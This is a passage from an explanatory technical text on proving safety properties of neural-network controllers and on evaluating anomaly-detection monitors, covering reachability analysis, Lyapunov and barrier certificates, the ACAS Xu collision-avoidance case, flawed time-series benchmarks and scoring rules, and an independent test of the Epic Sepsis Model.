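The most widely agreed practice is to freeze the weights before service, as Kurd and Kelly suggested in 2003. Fink and colleagues' review of verification methods starts from a fully trained network. Even leaving the standards aside, a developer would find the fifth design, which learns in service, the hardest to defend. Still, in the redesigned F-15 version, learning helped with a failure that a fixed controller handled less well, and a frozen network cannot adapt in a comparable way to damage that nobody foresaw.

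Engineers also tend to limit the network by conventional means, such as a local control system, a cap on the weights or a monitor that can override it. They agree much less on how much of the control to give the network. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* suggests that in the near term machine learning may do more to make proven controllers efficient than to replace them, but it also calls reinforcement learning especially attractive for insulin delivery because each dose affects later glucose levels.

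Insulin delivery is probably the clearest case of the disagreement. Everyone in the field works with much the same plant, sensor and target range, but the Virginia researchers trained a network to copy a predictive controller, the Oregon team kept the controller and added a network to detect meals, and de Farias and Bessa proposed a network that learns while it doses. The first design needs evidence that the network closely matches the original controller, the second needs detection rates and dose limits, and the third needs a stability proof. An assessor who had accepted one of these devices could therefore reuse little of that reasoning for the next.

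## Stating and proving that a controlled system stays safe over time

Engineers have to show that the plant stays within safe limits for as long as the network controls it, whichever design they choose. Showing this by counting failures could take millions of hours, so many researchers try to prove it mathematically. A proof can cover every state in a stated range, including untested ones. Its value depends on which property the researchers proved, how long the property holds and what they assumed about the plant.

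### Static and temporal properties

Fink and colleagues, who reviewed neural controllers for the particle physics laboratory CERN, distinguish static properties from temporal ones. A static property concerns a single calculation by the network:

for every input *x* in a set *X*, the output *f*(*x*) is in a set *Y*.

For the chemical vessel, one static property might be that the network opens the steam valve by at most 10% whenever the temperature reading is above 85 °C. A temporal property concerns the plant's trajectory, the sequence of states it passes through:

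at every time *t*, the state *x*(*t*) is in the safe set.

"The vessel never gets hotter than 95 °C" is a temporal property. Nobody can check it from the network's weights alone, because it also depends on how the vessel responds to the valve.

Either kind of property can hold without the other. The network might satisfy the 85 °C rule every time, yet steam already in the heating coil could raise the temperature past 95 °C. The network might also violate the rule once, just after a cold delivery of raw material, without the vessel ever getting too hot.

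### Requirements from three kinds of engineer

People from three fields usually have to specify these properties together, and Fink and colleagues report that misunderstandings are common. Functional safety engineers start from a risk analysis and specify what must not happen, such as the temperature exceeding 60 °C. Control engineers describe how the plant should behave, for example that the temperature should settle around 30 °C. Formal-methods experts, who prove that programs meet their specifications, need a formula that a computer can check.

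The control engineer's sentence leaves several details unspecified. If "around" means within 1 °C, a formal-methms expert could write a formula requiring the temperature to stay between 29 and 31 °C from some point in time onwards. A controller that takes a week to settle would satisfy this formula, so the control engineer may need to add a time limit. The formula also allows the temperature to reach 70 °C on the way, which the safety engineer's requirement forbids. In the process Fink and colleagues describe, the safety engineer writes the general requirement, the control engineer makes it concrete and the formal-methods expert encodes it. They often have to repeat these steps several times.

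*A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) points out that recent AI research mostly uses "stability" to mean that a model still works when the data change, while control engineers use it to describe how a system's state behaves over time. Members of a team could therefore agree that a network must be stable and then test two unrelated properties.

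Engineers at CERN wanted to know whether the neural network that controls a cooling tower could ever run the fans within a certain range of speeds. This question asks whether at least one such input exists, but verification programs check claims about all inputs. The question therefore has to be translated into the opposite claim, that no input produces a speed in the range. A proof of that claim means the fans can never run at those speeds, while a counterexample is an input that makes them do so. Neither result establishes that the water stays cool enough, because the property is static.

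### Proving a static property

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Consider a tiny network with one input *x*, two such units and one output *y*:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*), *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*), *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂.

Suppose *x* lies between −1 and 1, and engineers want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. They can propagate bounds through the network one layer at a time. Both *h*₁ and *h*₂ lie between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the calculation treats the two units as independent. They are never positive together, so the real maximum of *y* is 1.

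The remedy is to split the problem into two cases. If *x* is between −1 and 0, then *h*₁ is zero and *y* is at most 1. If *x* is between 0 and 1, then *h*₂ is zero and *y* is again at most 1, which proves the claim. A larger network may need many more splits, because each ReLU unit can be on or off, and 300 units have about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, good programs can rule out most combinations without examining them.

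Searching for a counterexample is much faster. A program can try many inputs and adjust the most promising ones to push *y* higher. One input with *y* above 1.5 disproves the claim, but finding none does not prove it. Many verification programs therefore search first and compute bounds only if they find no counterexample.

A proof also depends on the program that produced it. Computers round numbers, and a rounding error can make a verifier report a proof of a property that narrowly fails. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest in which a verifier earns 10 points for a right answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. In earlier years, the contest's numerical tolerances allowed two contradictory answers to count as correct, so the organisers tightened the rules in 2026. The developers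 of the second-placed program, vibecheck, created it in two months with an AI coding tool. An assessor who accepts a verifier's proof needs some reason to trust the verifier's code as well as the network.

### Following a set of states through the loop

To prove a temporal property, engineers can extend the same idea to the plant. Instead of simulating one trajectory at a time, they calculate the reachable set, which contains every state that the plant could be in:

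1. Start with the set of all permitted starting states.
2. Calculate bounds on the actions that the network could take in those states.
3. Calculate bounds on the states that those actions could lead to.
4. Check whether any of these states is unsafe. If not, return to step 2 with the new set.

Engineers can rarely calculate the exact set of states the plant can reach, so they use a larger set that is sure to contain it. If the larger set contains no unsafe state, the plant cannot reach one. But the excess becomes part of the starting set for the next round of the calculation and can grow each time.

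The calculated bounds on a system's state can grow quickly even when the real deviation is shrinking. In the process *x*(*t*+1) = 1.2*x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*), the controller *u* = −0.5*x* reduces the deviation to 0.7 of its size at each step. But if a program uses only the separate ranges of *x*, from −*r* to *r*, and *u*, from −0.5*r* to 0.5*r*, it has to allow for the worst combination of the two. Its bound on the next state is then 1.2*r* + 0.5*r* = 1.7*r*, so the calculated set grows by 70% at each step.

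Better programs track how the action depends on the state. Suppose a network approximates the good controller, and a program can prove that its output is always within 0.001 of −0.5*x*. The bound on the next state is then 0.7*r* + 0.001. The table compares the three calculations for a starting deviation of at most 0.01.

| Step | Real limit for the good controller | Bound if state and action vary separately | Bound if the program tracks the relation to within 0.001 |
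|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.0017 | 0.14 | 0.0045 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 2.0 | 0.0035 |

If the safe limit is 0.1, the separate calculation is inconclusive by the fifth step, even though the system is safe. An inconclusive result is therefore not evidence of danger. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a contest for verifying networks together with the plants they control. In a spacecraft docking problem, the simulated trajectories looked stable, but the reachable set calculated by the program CORA grew so fast that CORA could not prove anything.

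This kind of calculation normally covers only the number of steps the engineers choose, but sometimes they can extend it indefinitely. In the last column, every state within 0.01 leads to a state within 0.008, which is still inside the starting set. The same argument applies to every later step, so the deviation never exceeds 0.01.

Cameras make the calculation harder because engineers must also bound the images. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, note that tilting a camera slightly can change every pixel, so a limit on the change in each pixel would be too loose to be useful. They instead treat each moving object as a piece of the picture that shifts or rotates with the plant's state. They can then calculate which images the camera could produce, which actions the network could take in response, and which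 states could follow. They tested the method on simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. A street contains far more objects, and nobody can list in advance how all of them might move.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Another approach is to look for a function, called a certificate, that assigns each state a number and obeys a rule at every step. If the rule holds for each single step, engineers can draw conclusions about all later steps without following the plant through them.

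A Lyapunov function *V* is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step until the plant reaches the target. Suppose that it always falls by at least a fixed fraction, so that

*V*(next state) ≤ *cV*(state), with *c* less than 1.

After *t* steps, *V* is at most *c*ᵗ times its starting value, so it approaches zero and the plant approaches its target. For the scalar process, *V* = *x*² works because the good controller multiplies it by 0.7² = 0.49 at each step. Of the two faulty networks with equally large errors, the one that outputs −0.85*x* satisfies the rule because it multiplies *V* by about 0.12, while the one that outputs −0.15*x* breaks it because it multiplies *V* by about 1.10.

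A barrier function *h* is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The rule is

*h*(next state) ≥ (1 − *γ*)*h*(state), with 0 < *γ* ≤ 1.

If the plant starts in the safe set, *h* after *t* steps is at least (1 − *γ*)ᵗ times its starting value. This lower bound is never negative, so the plant never leaves the safe set. For the 60 °C limit, engineers could use *h* = 60 − temperature. With *γ* = 0.2, the plant can use at most a fifth of its remaining margin at each step, so the temperature may rise from 50 °C to at most 52 °C, or from 59 °C to at most 59.2 °C. With *γ* = 1, the rule requires only that the next state is safe. Engineers can also use a barrier function as a filter that corrects a network's actions while the system runs.

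The two certificates prove different things. A plant that stayed at 59 °C forever would satisfy the barrier rule but would never approach a target of 30 °C. A Lyapunov function proves that the plant approaches the target, but if the state includes both temperature and pressure, *V* may fall while the temperature temporarily rises. The Lyapunov function proves that the plant stays below 60 °C only if every state where *V* is no higher than its starting value is below 60 °C. Fink and colleagues describe combined functions that prove both properties.

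| Method | What it can prove | For how long | What a failure to prove it may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propagating bounds through the network | Every input in *X* gives an output in *Y* | One calculation | The bounds are too loose, or the claim is false |
| Reachability | The plant avoids unsafe states from the permitted starts | A chosen number of steps, sometimes longer | The set is too large, or the plant is unsafe |
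| Lyapunov function | The plant approaches its target | Without limit | Another function might work, or the plant is unstable |
| Barrier function | The plant never leaves the safe set | Without limit | Another function might work, or the plant is unsafe |

Certificates turn a question about behavior over time into a static one, because engineers only have to check the barrier rule for a single step from every safe state. A program that verifies networks can do this if it can also handle the plant's equations. The check must cover the whole safe set, because the plant could escape through one small region where the rule fails. Finding a suitable function is quick for the scalar process, but Fink and colleagues call constructing valid certificates for large nonlinear networks an active research challenge.

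### ACAS Xu: proved advice and simulated collisions

ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has become a standard test case for these methods. Its developers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 GB. Aircraft computers have limited memory, so researchers explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 MB. Each network receives the distance to another aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: carry on, or turn left or right at 1.5° or 3° per second. The system chooses a network based on its previous advice and the time until the aircraft are at the same altitude.

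Katz and colleagues checked ten static properties of an early prototype. Six held for every network they tested, including the property that the network never advises carrying on when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Another held for 41 of the 45 networks, and their program timed out on the other four. It also timed out on a property covering almost all possible inputs to one network.

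The remaining two properties failed. One failed on 35 of 36 networks, which the researchers later judged acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice. For the other, the check found an input for which a network's advice disagreed with the original table, and the researchers planned to correct this by retraining. At the time, these were the largest networks for which anyone had proved such properties.

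In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) asked whether an aircraft that followed the system's advice would avoid a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. They assumed, in the system's favour, that sensors were perfect, that the aircraft obeyed each piece of advice at once, and that the intruder flew straight at a constant speed.

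Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions. For each small group of collision states, a program calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and kept only the positions from which the networks would have given the advice that led to the collision. It repeated this until no earlier positions remained or it reached a position beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet, where an encounter begins. They rounded positions, speeds and angles to a grid before passing them to the networks, to keep the number of possible inputs finite. The first version divided the collision states into 1,267,200 groups.

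The program usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the encounters without rounding, and the original networks also allowed the near-collisions. In one, a slow aircraft began turning as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but still did not get out of its way. In another, the aircraft was already moving clear of an intruder behind it when the system turned it back into the intruder's path. Near the end of a third, the advice switched from a gentle left turn to a sharp right turn just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180° to +180°. These angles describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input scale.

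### How both results can be true

The two studies are consistent because the 2017 properties cover small regions and only one piece of advice at a time. The property about an approaching intruder applies at distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, when the aircraft fly at no less than 980 and 960 feet per second. At those speeds they would meet in under a second. Even the sharpest turn would move the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time, far too little to prevent a near-collision if they are at the same altitude. Another property requires a sharp right turn when an intruder approaching from the left is 250 to 400 feet away, which is already a near-collision by Bak and Tran's definition.

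Proving that the network gives sensible advice in these situations does not show that its earlier advice would keep the aircraft out of them. Katz and colleagues recognised this and hoped to combine their method with an analysis of how the aircraft move.

Bak and Tran also proved that, when the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the system with rounded inputs was safe against intruders at any speed in the design range. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. They found a near-collision in the original system at 964 feet per second.

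The proof applies to the rounded system, not the original networks, although developers could put the rounded version into service. It also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. If two aircraft fly head-on at 1,200 feet per second each, the gap between them closes by 2,400 feet between checks, so they could cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone undetected. Bak and Tran say that established methods could extend the analysis to the time between checks.

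Random simulation would have missed many of the failures. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each, the same batch size that the system's developers had used in an earlier evaluation. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude throughout, there were about 17 near-collisions per batch. When they started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07 per batch, so at least 93 of the 100 batches had none. A developer who had run one of the batches with no near-collisions could have claimed, by the 3/*n* rule, a rate below two in a million. That claim would have been correct for encounters chosen at random, but the developer would not have learned that the system could steer an aircraft into a collision.

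### Problem sizes in the 2026 competitions

Two annual competitions show how much harder it is to verify a network together with the plant it controls than to verify the network alone. VNN-COMP poses problems about networks alone, and ARCH-COMP has a category for networks that control simulated plants. The table combines figures from Ladner et al. and Sasaki et al.

| | VNN-COMP 2026: network alone | ARCH-COMP 2026: network and plant |
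|---|---|---|
| Programs taking part | 13 | 4 |
| Problems | 30 groups, with 3,618 individual problems | 12 groups, most with one to three problems |
| Largest network described | 138 million weights | Two layers of 256 units, or about 68,000 weights |
| Largest number of inputs or states | 1.2 million inputs | 12 state variables |
| Time that a proof covers | One calculation | 0.4 to 40 seconds |

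The largest network in VNN-COMP is about 2,000 times the size of the largest controller in ARCH-COMP, but the programs do not necessarily solve the largest problems that the organisers set. According to Fink and colleagues, the best programs have proved properties of networks with up to tens of thousands of ReLU units. Most programs also prove only local properties, for instance that small changes to one image do not alter its class. A proof about a very large network can therefore cover only a tiny part of its possible inputs.

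CORA's results better show what is possible with a plant. It proved the required property in 14 of 23 problems, disproved it in seven and could not decide two. It proved that a drone with 12 state variables would reach the right altitude within five seconds. It also proved, in about three seconds of computing, that a car would keep a safe distance for five seconds after the vehicle in front began to brake, but only for a narrow set of starting conditions in which each vehicle's speed varied by 0.2 metres per second. For a pole balanced on a cart, CORA succeeded only after its developers reduced the range of each of the four starting values to 40% of its original width, which left less than 3% of the original set.

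The way developers train a controller can make it easier to verify. Sasaki and colleagues compared two networks of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle. One was trained in the ordinary way, on single points, and the other on whole sets of states. The verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. Developers who intend to prove something about a network therefore have good reason to plan for the proof before training.

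All these proofs cover short periods, while the vessel's controller might run for years. Certificates could cover the longer period, but the certificate problems in VNN-COMP are small. One is to prove stability for a network with 275 weights and six inputs, and another uses networks with 1,000 to 4,000 weights. Networks of this size might be enough for a temperature controller with a few sensors, but they are far too small for driving by camera.

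### Assumptions that published guarantees leave out

In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) examined 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 about computer-controlled physical systems. They collected 321 guarantees and the 423 assumptions they rest on, and labelled each assumption by subject. About 54% of the labels concerned the model, such as its mathematical form or how well it matches the plant. Only 8.5% concerned sensors or the programs that interpret their readings.

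Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, and it usually depends on accurate measurements. Li and colleagues conclude that many papers assume good sensors without saying so. As a better example, they cite a paper whose safety guarantee holds only if no more than *k* of any *m* consecutive readings are missing. An engineer can check this condition against a real sensor's records.

The papers also rarely stated assumptions about neural networks. Most treated a network as just another smooth function and set no limit, for example, on how sharply its output could change when its input changed slightly. Many safety guarantees held only from certain starting states. This is legitimate, but a user could easily mistake such a guarantee for a general one.

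These percentages describe what researchers write and may not reflect what engineers check. Li and colleagues classified the assumptions by hand, and they acknowledge that their broad category for models may include some assumptions about sensors and networks. They also note that page limits may explain some omissions, but an assessor can check only the assumptions that are written down.

Where chance is involved, Li and colleagues recommend stating two probabilities: how often the property must hold when the system runs, and how confident the developers are in that figure given their limited data. The 3/*n* rule has this form because it gives a limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence.

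### When the plant differs from its model

The main objection to all these proofs is that they apply to a model of the plant, not to the plant itself. A barrier function may prove that the modelled temperature never exceeds 60 °C, but the real vessel may have a sticking valve that the model leaves out. According to Li and colleagues, the real system has a property if the model has it and all the assumptions linking the model to reality are true, but the mathematics establishes only the first condition.

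Simulation has the same weakness, but a proof can partly address it by covering a range of plants. The network that outputs −0.22*x* keeps the scalar process stable if the growth factor is 1.2 but not if it is 1.25. A proof with *V* = *x*² therefore succeeds if it only has to cover 1.2, but fails if it must cover every factor from 1.15 to 1.25. The good controller, −0.5*x*, passes easily for the whole range.

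Wider ranges make the calculation harder because the reachable sets start larger and grow faster, so researchers may choose ranges narrower than the real uncertainty. The ARCH-COMP problem about steering a simple wheeled vehicle allows for unknown acceleration errors of only 0.0001 in either direction. A range also helps only with the quantities that engineers thought to vary. If the model has no term for a sticking valve, no range of growth factors will represent one properly.

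Engineers can also test the assumptions directly. If a proof assumes that the vessel heats by at most 0.5 °C per second with the valve fully open, they can measure the heating rate before the vessel enters service and keep checking later readings against that limit. This is much easier than confirming a very low failure rate, because every hour of operation provides evidence about the heating rate, whether or not anything goes wrong. The method requires a safe response in case the assumption proves false while the vessel is running.

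The objection is weaker when an analysis finds a failure. Bak and Tran deliberately left out sensor noise and turning intruders to give the system the best chance of succeeding, and it still steered one aircraft into the path of another. Real conditions might have prevented that particular encounter, but the developers could not expect noisier sensors and less predictable intruders to make the system safe.

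## Neural networks that monitor a changing process

When an engineer checks each new temperature reading against the heating rate assumed in a proof, they are already monitoring the vessel. A monitor does not act on the plant, but after each reading it must determine whether the process has changed in a way that matters. Like a scan classifier, it can raise a false alarm or miss a real problem. It can also raise a correct alarm too late, an error that a scan classifier cannot make.

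### Predicting normal readings

Recordings of faults are scarce, so developers often train a network on normal operation alone. The network learns to predict the next reading from earlier ones. In service, a program subtracts each prediction from the measured value to get the residual. This residual should stay small while the process behaves as it did in the training data, and an alarm sounds when the residual crosses a threshold. The same design can monitor another neural network instead of a plant.

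The predictor can be very simple. Yugay, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back*, use a weighted sum of the last *p* readings,

prediction(*t*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*y*(*t*−1) + … + *w*ₚ*y*(*t*−*p*),

and take the squared residual as the anomaly score. Suppose that the vessel's temperature normally moves halfway back to 80 °C each minute, so that the prediction is 40 plus half the last reading. A reading of 84 °C straight after one of 88 °C is exactly what the formula predicts, and its score is zero. After a reading of 76 °C, the prediction is 78 °C, so the same 84 °C has a residual of 6 degrees and a score of 36. A novelty check on single inputs could not tell these two situations apart.

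A predictor that relies on recent readings can miss a lasting fault, because the faulty readings soon become its inputs. Suppose a predictor forecasts each minute's temperature by repeating the previous minute's reading. If the temperature jumps from 80 to 90 °C and stays there, the residual is 10 degrees for one minute and then zero. *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports this pattern for a large pretrained forecasting network on SWaT, a set of recordings from a water treatment test plant. The prediction error rose sharply when an anomaly began and ended but was close to zero in between, so the method missed lasting anomalies almost entirely.

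A slow fault is even harder to find this way. If the temperature creeps up by 0.05 °C a minute, the residual never exceeds 0.05 °C, although the vessel is 3 °C hotter after an hour. Engineers can avoid the problem by predicting the temperature from other signals, such as the valve position and the flow of raw material. The residual then lasts as long as the fault does, unless the fault also affects those signals.

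### Predicting a labelled event

A large residual means that something unusual has happened, but not that it is dangerous. *HieraNTP* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recording with a regular cycle, in which some peaks are missing and some cycles are disrupted. Both break the pattern, but the people who labelled the recording counted only the disrupted cycles as anomalies. On a chemical vessel, a dangerous slow leak may produce a much smaller residual than starting a new batch does.

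The alternative is to train the network on records in which experts have marked the event of interest. Its output might be the probability that a patient will develop sepsis within six hours. Training then works as it does for scans, and the network can learn to ignore harmless changes. But developers need records of many events, and they cannot expect the network to recognise kinds of event missing from those records. They must also agree on when each event began. If two doctors date the start of a patient's decline three hours apart, their labels will disagree on whether an alarm between those times gave advance warning or came late.

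| | Predict normal readings | Predict a labelled event |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Normal operation | Histories with and without the event |
| Output | How unusual the latest readings are | How likely the event is within a set time |
| Typical false alarm | A harmless change of routine | A patient who resembles earlier cases but stays well |
| Typical miss | A fault that begins slowly or that the network learns to predict | A kind of event that was absent from the training data |

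### Fewer false alarms or a shorter delay

Consider a monitor that checks each hospital patient once a minute and has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each reading. Over a day, this gives

1,440 × 0.001 ≈ 1.4 false alarms per patient,

or about 29 on a 20-bed ward. If two patients a day really do get worse and the monitor catches both, 29 of the 31 alarms are still false. At five minutes each, they take up almost two and a half hours of nursing time.

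Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. Suppose a stable patient's residuals are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3.09 then gives a false alarm on 0.1% of readings. If the patient's condition shifts the mean residual to 1, each reading has only a 1.8% chance of exceeding the threshold. With one reading a minute, the alarm comes after 55 minutes on average.

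Engineers can do better by adding up evidence from successive readings. In a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, the program updates a running total,

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t*−1) + *r*(*t*) − 0.5),

where *r* is the residual, and raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a limit. In normal operation, subtracting 0.5 at each step keeps pulling the total back to zero. After a shift of 1, the total grows by about 0.5 per reading. The table gives approximate averages.

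| Alarm rule | False alarms per patient per day | Delay after a shift of 1 | Delay after a shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One residual above 3.09 | 1.4 | 55 minutes | 2 minutes |
| One residual above 4.26 | 0.014 | 30 hours | 10 minutes |
| Running total above 5 | 1.5 | 10 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Running total above 9.65 | 0.014 | 20 minutes | 4 minutes |

The last rule would give the whole ward one false alarm every three or four days and still detect the small shift in 20 minutes. Real monitors do worse because residuals are rarely this regular. If the network's predictions are slightly wrong for one healthy patient, so that the mean residual is 0.5 instead of zero, the running total no longer tends to fall back. With a limit of 5, it raises about 38 false alarms a day for this patient, compared with about seven for a single-reading threshold of 3.09. Adding up the residuals therefore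 makes a monitor more sensitive both to changes in the patient and to errors in the network.

The acceptable delay depends on what people can do with the warning. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, imagine a weakening pump that spoils one batch each night for ten nights. One program detects only the first failure and another only the last. Each finds one anomaly in ten, but the first could save ten batches and the second only one.

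### Test recordings with easy or doubtful answers

Researchers compare monitors on public collections of recorded signals in which someone has labelled the anomalies. Wu and Keogh examined the most popular ones, from Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and a group known for the OMNI data, and described four flaws:

- Many of the problems are trivial. A single line of code, which mostly looked for unusually large jumps between neighbouring readings, solved 316 of Yahoo's 367 recordings.
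- Some recordings contain far too many anomalies. In a few of NASA's, a single anomaly makes up more than half of the test data.
- Some labels look wrong. A record of New York taxi demand has five labelled anomalies, but Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that were just as unusual, including Independence Day. A program that found only those would score zero.
- Many anomalies come near the end, because machines often run until they fail. A program that always flags the last reading therefore has a good chance of being right.

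The figure of 316 overstates how well one line of code would work as a monitor, because Wu and Keogh searched for the best settings for each recording separately, using known answers that would not be available in service. But the result supports their main point, that a high score on these recordings is poor evidence that a task needs a complicated network.

They recommended abandoning the old collections and published a new archive of 250 recordings with one anomaly each. Where they could, they used a second signal to confirm the anomaly's label. In one recording, a subtle irregularity in a patient's pulse coincides with an abnormal heartbeat on a simultaneous electrocardiogram.

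In *The Elephant in the Room*, Liu and Paparrizos object that real recordings usually contain more than one anomaly, and that the archive leaves other suspicious stretches unlabelled. They see some value in trivial problems, because sophisticated methods sometimes fail even on those. Their benchmark, TSB-AD, published in 2024, contains 1,070 recordings from 40 datasets. Four people inspected the recordings with help from detection programs. They were more likely to keep a recording if at least one program could find its anomalies. This guards against meaningless labels but may remove some of the hardest real faults.

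### Scoring rules that reward random alarms

Even with perfect labels, researchers disagree about how to score a monitor. For years, many used point adjustment, which gives a monitor credit for a whole anomaly if it flags any reading within that anomaly. According to *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), the reasoning was that one alarm is enough for a human operator to look at the signal and find the rest.

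The rule is far too generous when anomalies last a long time. Take a day of 1,440 readings with one anomaly of 100 readings, and a program that flags 5% of readings at random. The chance that it hits the anomaly at least once is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

The program also raises about 67 false alarms. Researchers usually combine precision, the share of flagged readings that are anomalous, and recall, the share of anomalous readings that the program flags, into a single number between 0 and 1:

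F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Without adjustment, the random program flags about 5 of the 100 anomalous readings, with a precision of about 7%, a recall of 5% and an F1 score of 0.06. With adjustment, all 100 count as detected, which raises its precision to 60%, its recall to 100% and its F1 score to 0.75, although it uses no information about the process.

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2021) showed that random scores could easily match the best published methods under point adjustment. Liu and Paparrizos found a weaker effect when they compared a random score with 32 real detectors under the same rule. The random score ranked 26th, which is still alarming for a safety engineer because several real detectors ranked below it.

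Scoring each reading separately stops random programs from doing well, but it heavily penalizes a program that is a few readings late, even when the label is imprecise. Other measures therefore give partial credit for near misses. Liu and Paparrizos recommend VUS-PR, which places a tolerance zone around each anomaly and averages the results over many thresholds and zone widths. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that widening the zone can also raise a program's score by chance, without better detection, and proposes subtracting the score a random program would get.

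Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested the newer measures by running random programs on Wu and Keogh's archive and counting how often they reached 90% of the score of the best of six real detectors. A single random run did so on at most 11% of the recordings, whichever of the newer measures Lyu used. But researchers often train a network several times and report only the best result. When Lyu did the same with random programs and scored them with affiliation-F1, the best of three runs reached the 90% mark on a quarter of the recordings, and the best of 41 did so on 98%. With VUS-PR, the share rose only from 2% to 8%.

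VUS-PR therefore looks like the better choice for comparing research methods, but it does not meet an assessor's needs. It is designed to tolerate small delays, but those delays may be what matters on a ward. It also averages over all thresholds, while a hospital has to choose one before it knows the results. Liu and Paparrizos treat that choice as a separate problem. A variant of point adjustment described in *Navigating the Metric Maze* is closer to a safety requirement, because it counts an anomaly as detected only if the alarm comes within a set number of readings. It can still overstate precision, so developers would also have to report false alarms per day.

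No single measure of anomaly detection performance is likely to suit every purpose. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) lists properties a good measure should have and finds that none of the existing measures it considers has them all. It then constructs one that meets all the simple properties. But how many false alarms are acceptable in exchange for one hour of earlier warning depends on the patient or the plant, so it cannot be derived mathematically.

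### Deep networks against simple methods

Liu and Paparrizos compared 40 anomaly-detection methods on the TSB-AD benchmark, from decades-old statistics to large pretrained networks. Statistical methods took more than half of the top 12 places on recordings of a single signal. The top-ranked method, Sub-PCA, cuts the signal into short stretches and looks for those that a few typical shapes cannot reproduce. Neural networks did better on recordings of several signals, where two of them ranked in the top three alongside another simple statistical method. Simple network designs generally outperformed more elaborate ones.

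Yugay and colleagues report that the weighted sum of past readings consistently matches or beats the best deep networks and needs orders of magnitude less computing. They also prove that, if the normal signal belongs to a broad class of random processes with constant statistical properties, the best prediction from a fixed number of past readings is a weighted sum of this kind, so a deep network could not improve on it. However, the proof does not cover a plant that behaves differently at different temperatures. Some of their test data also come from the Yahoo and Numenta collections, which Wu and Keogh wanted researchers to abandon because simple methods solve them easily.

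The most recent result favours a method that includes neural networks. Li, Shao and colleagues trained networks to predict signals at six time scales. They then used labelled anomalies to train a separate program, which combines thousands of measures of the prediction error. In November 2026, they reported VUS-PR scores 12.0% higher than the best earlier method on TSB-AD's single-signal recordings and 15.5% higher on those with several signals. But the program uses the complete recording to score each moment, including data from after that moment. A bedside monitor doesn't have that later data, so the result does not show how quickly the method would raise an alarm in use.

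Developers therefore have no agreed type of network to start from, and often no clear reason to use a deep one. A sensible approach is to start with a weighted sum or another simple detector, and use a network only if it gives earlier warnings on the plant's own data at the same rate of false alarms.

### Sepsis warnings in hospitals

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It can kill within days, and early antibiotics help, so an early warning is useful. The Epic Sepsis Model, part of a record system that many US hospitals use, recalculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes. It was a logistic regression, which is in effect a neural network with a single unit, but a larger network would be hard to test for the same reasons.

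In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, in 2,552 of which the patient developed sepsis. At a threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the results were:

| | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of those it flagged had the condition, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. Clinicians gave antibiotics in time, without needing the alert, to all but 183 of the 843 patients it correctly flagged.

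Wong and colleagues also calculated how well the model ranked patients. Given a randomly chosen patient with sepsis and another without, the model scored the one with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic, the developer, had reported 76–83%, so hospitals that relied on its figures would have expected the model to perform much better than it did at Michigan.

In a later Michigan study, published in 2024, Kamran and colleagues examined how much of the model's success came from information that doctors already had. When they included scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients correctly about 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to about 50% when they used only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. This is probably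 because doctors who suspect sepsis order tests and drugs, and the model responds to those orders. A monitor can therefore look accurate in a retrospective test while adding little to what clinicians already suspect.

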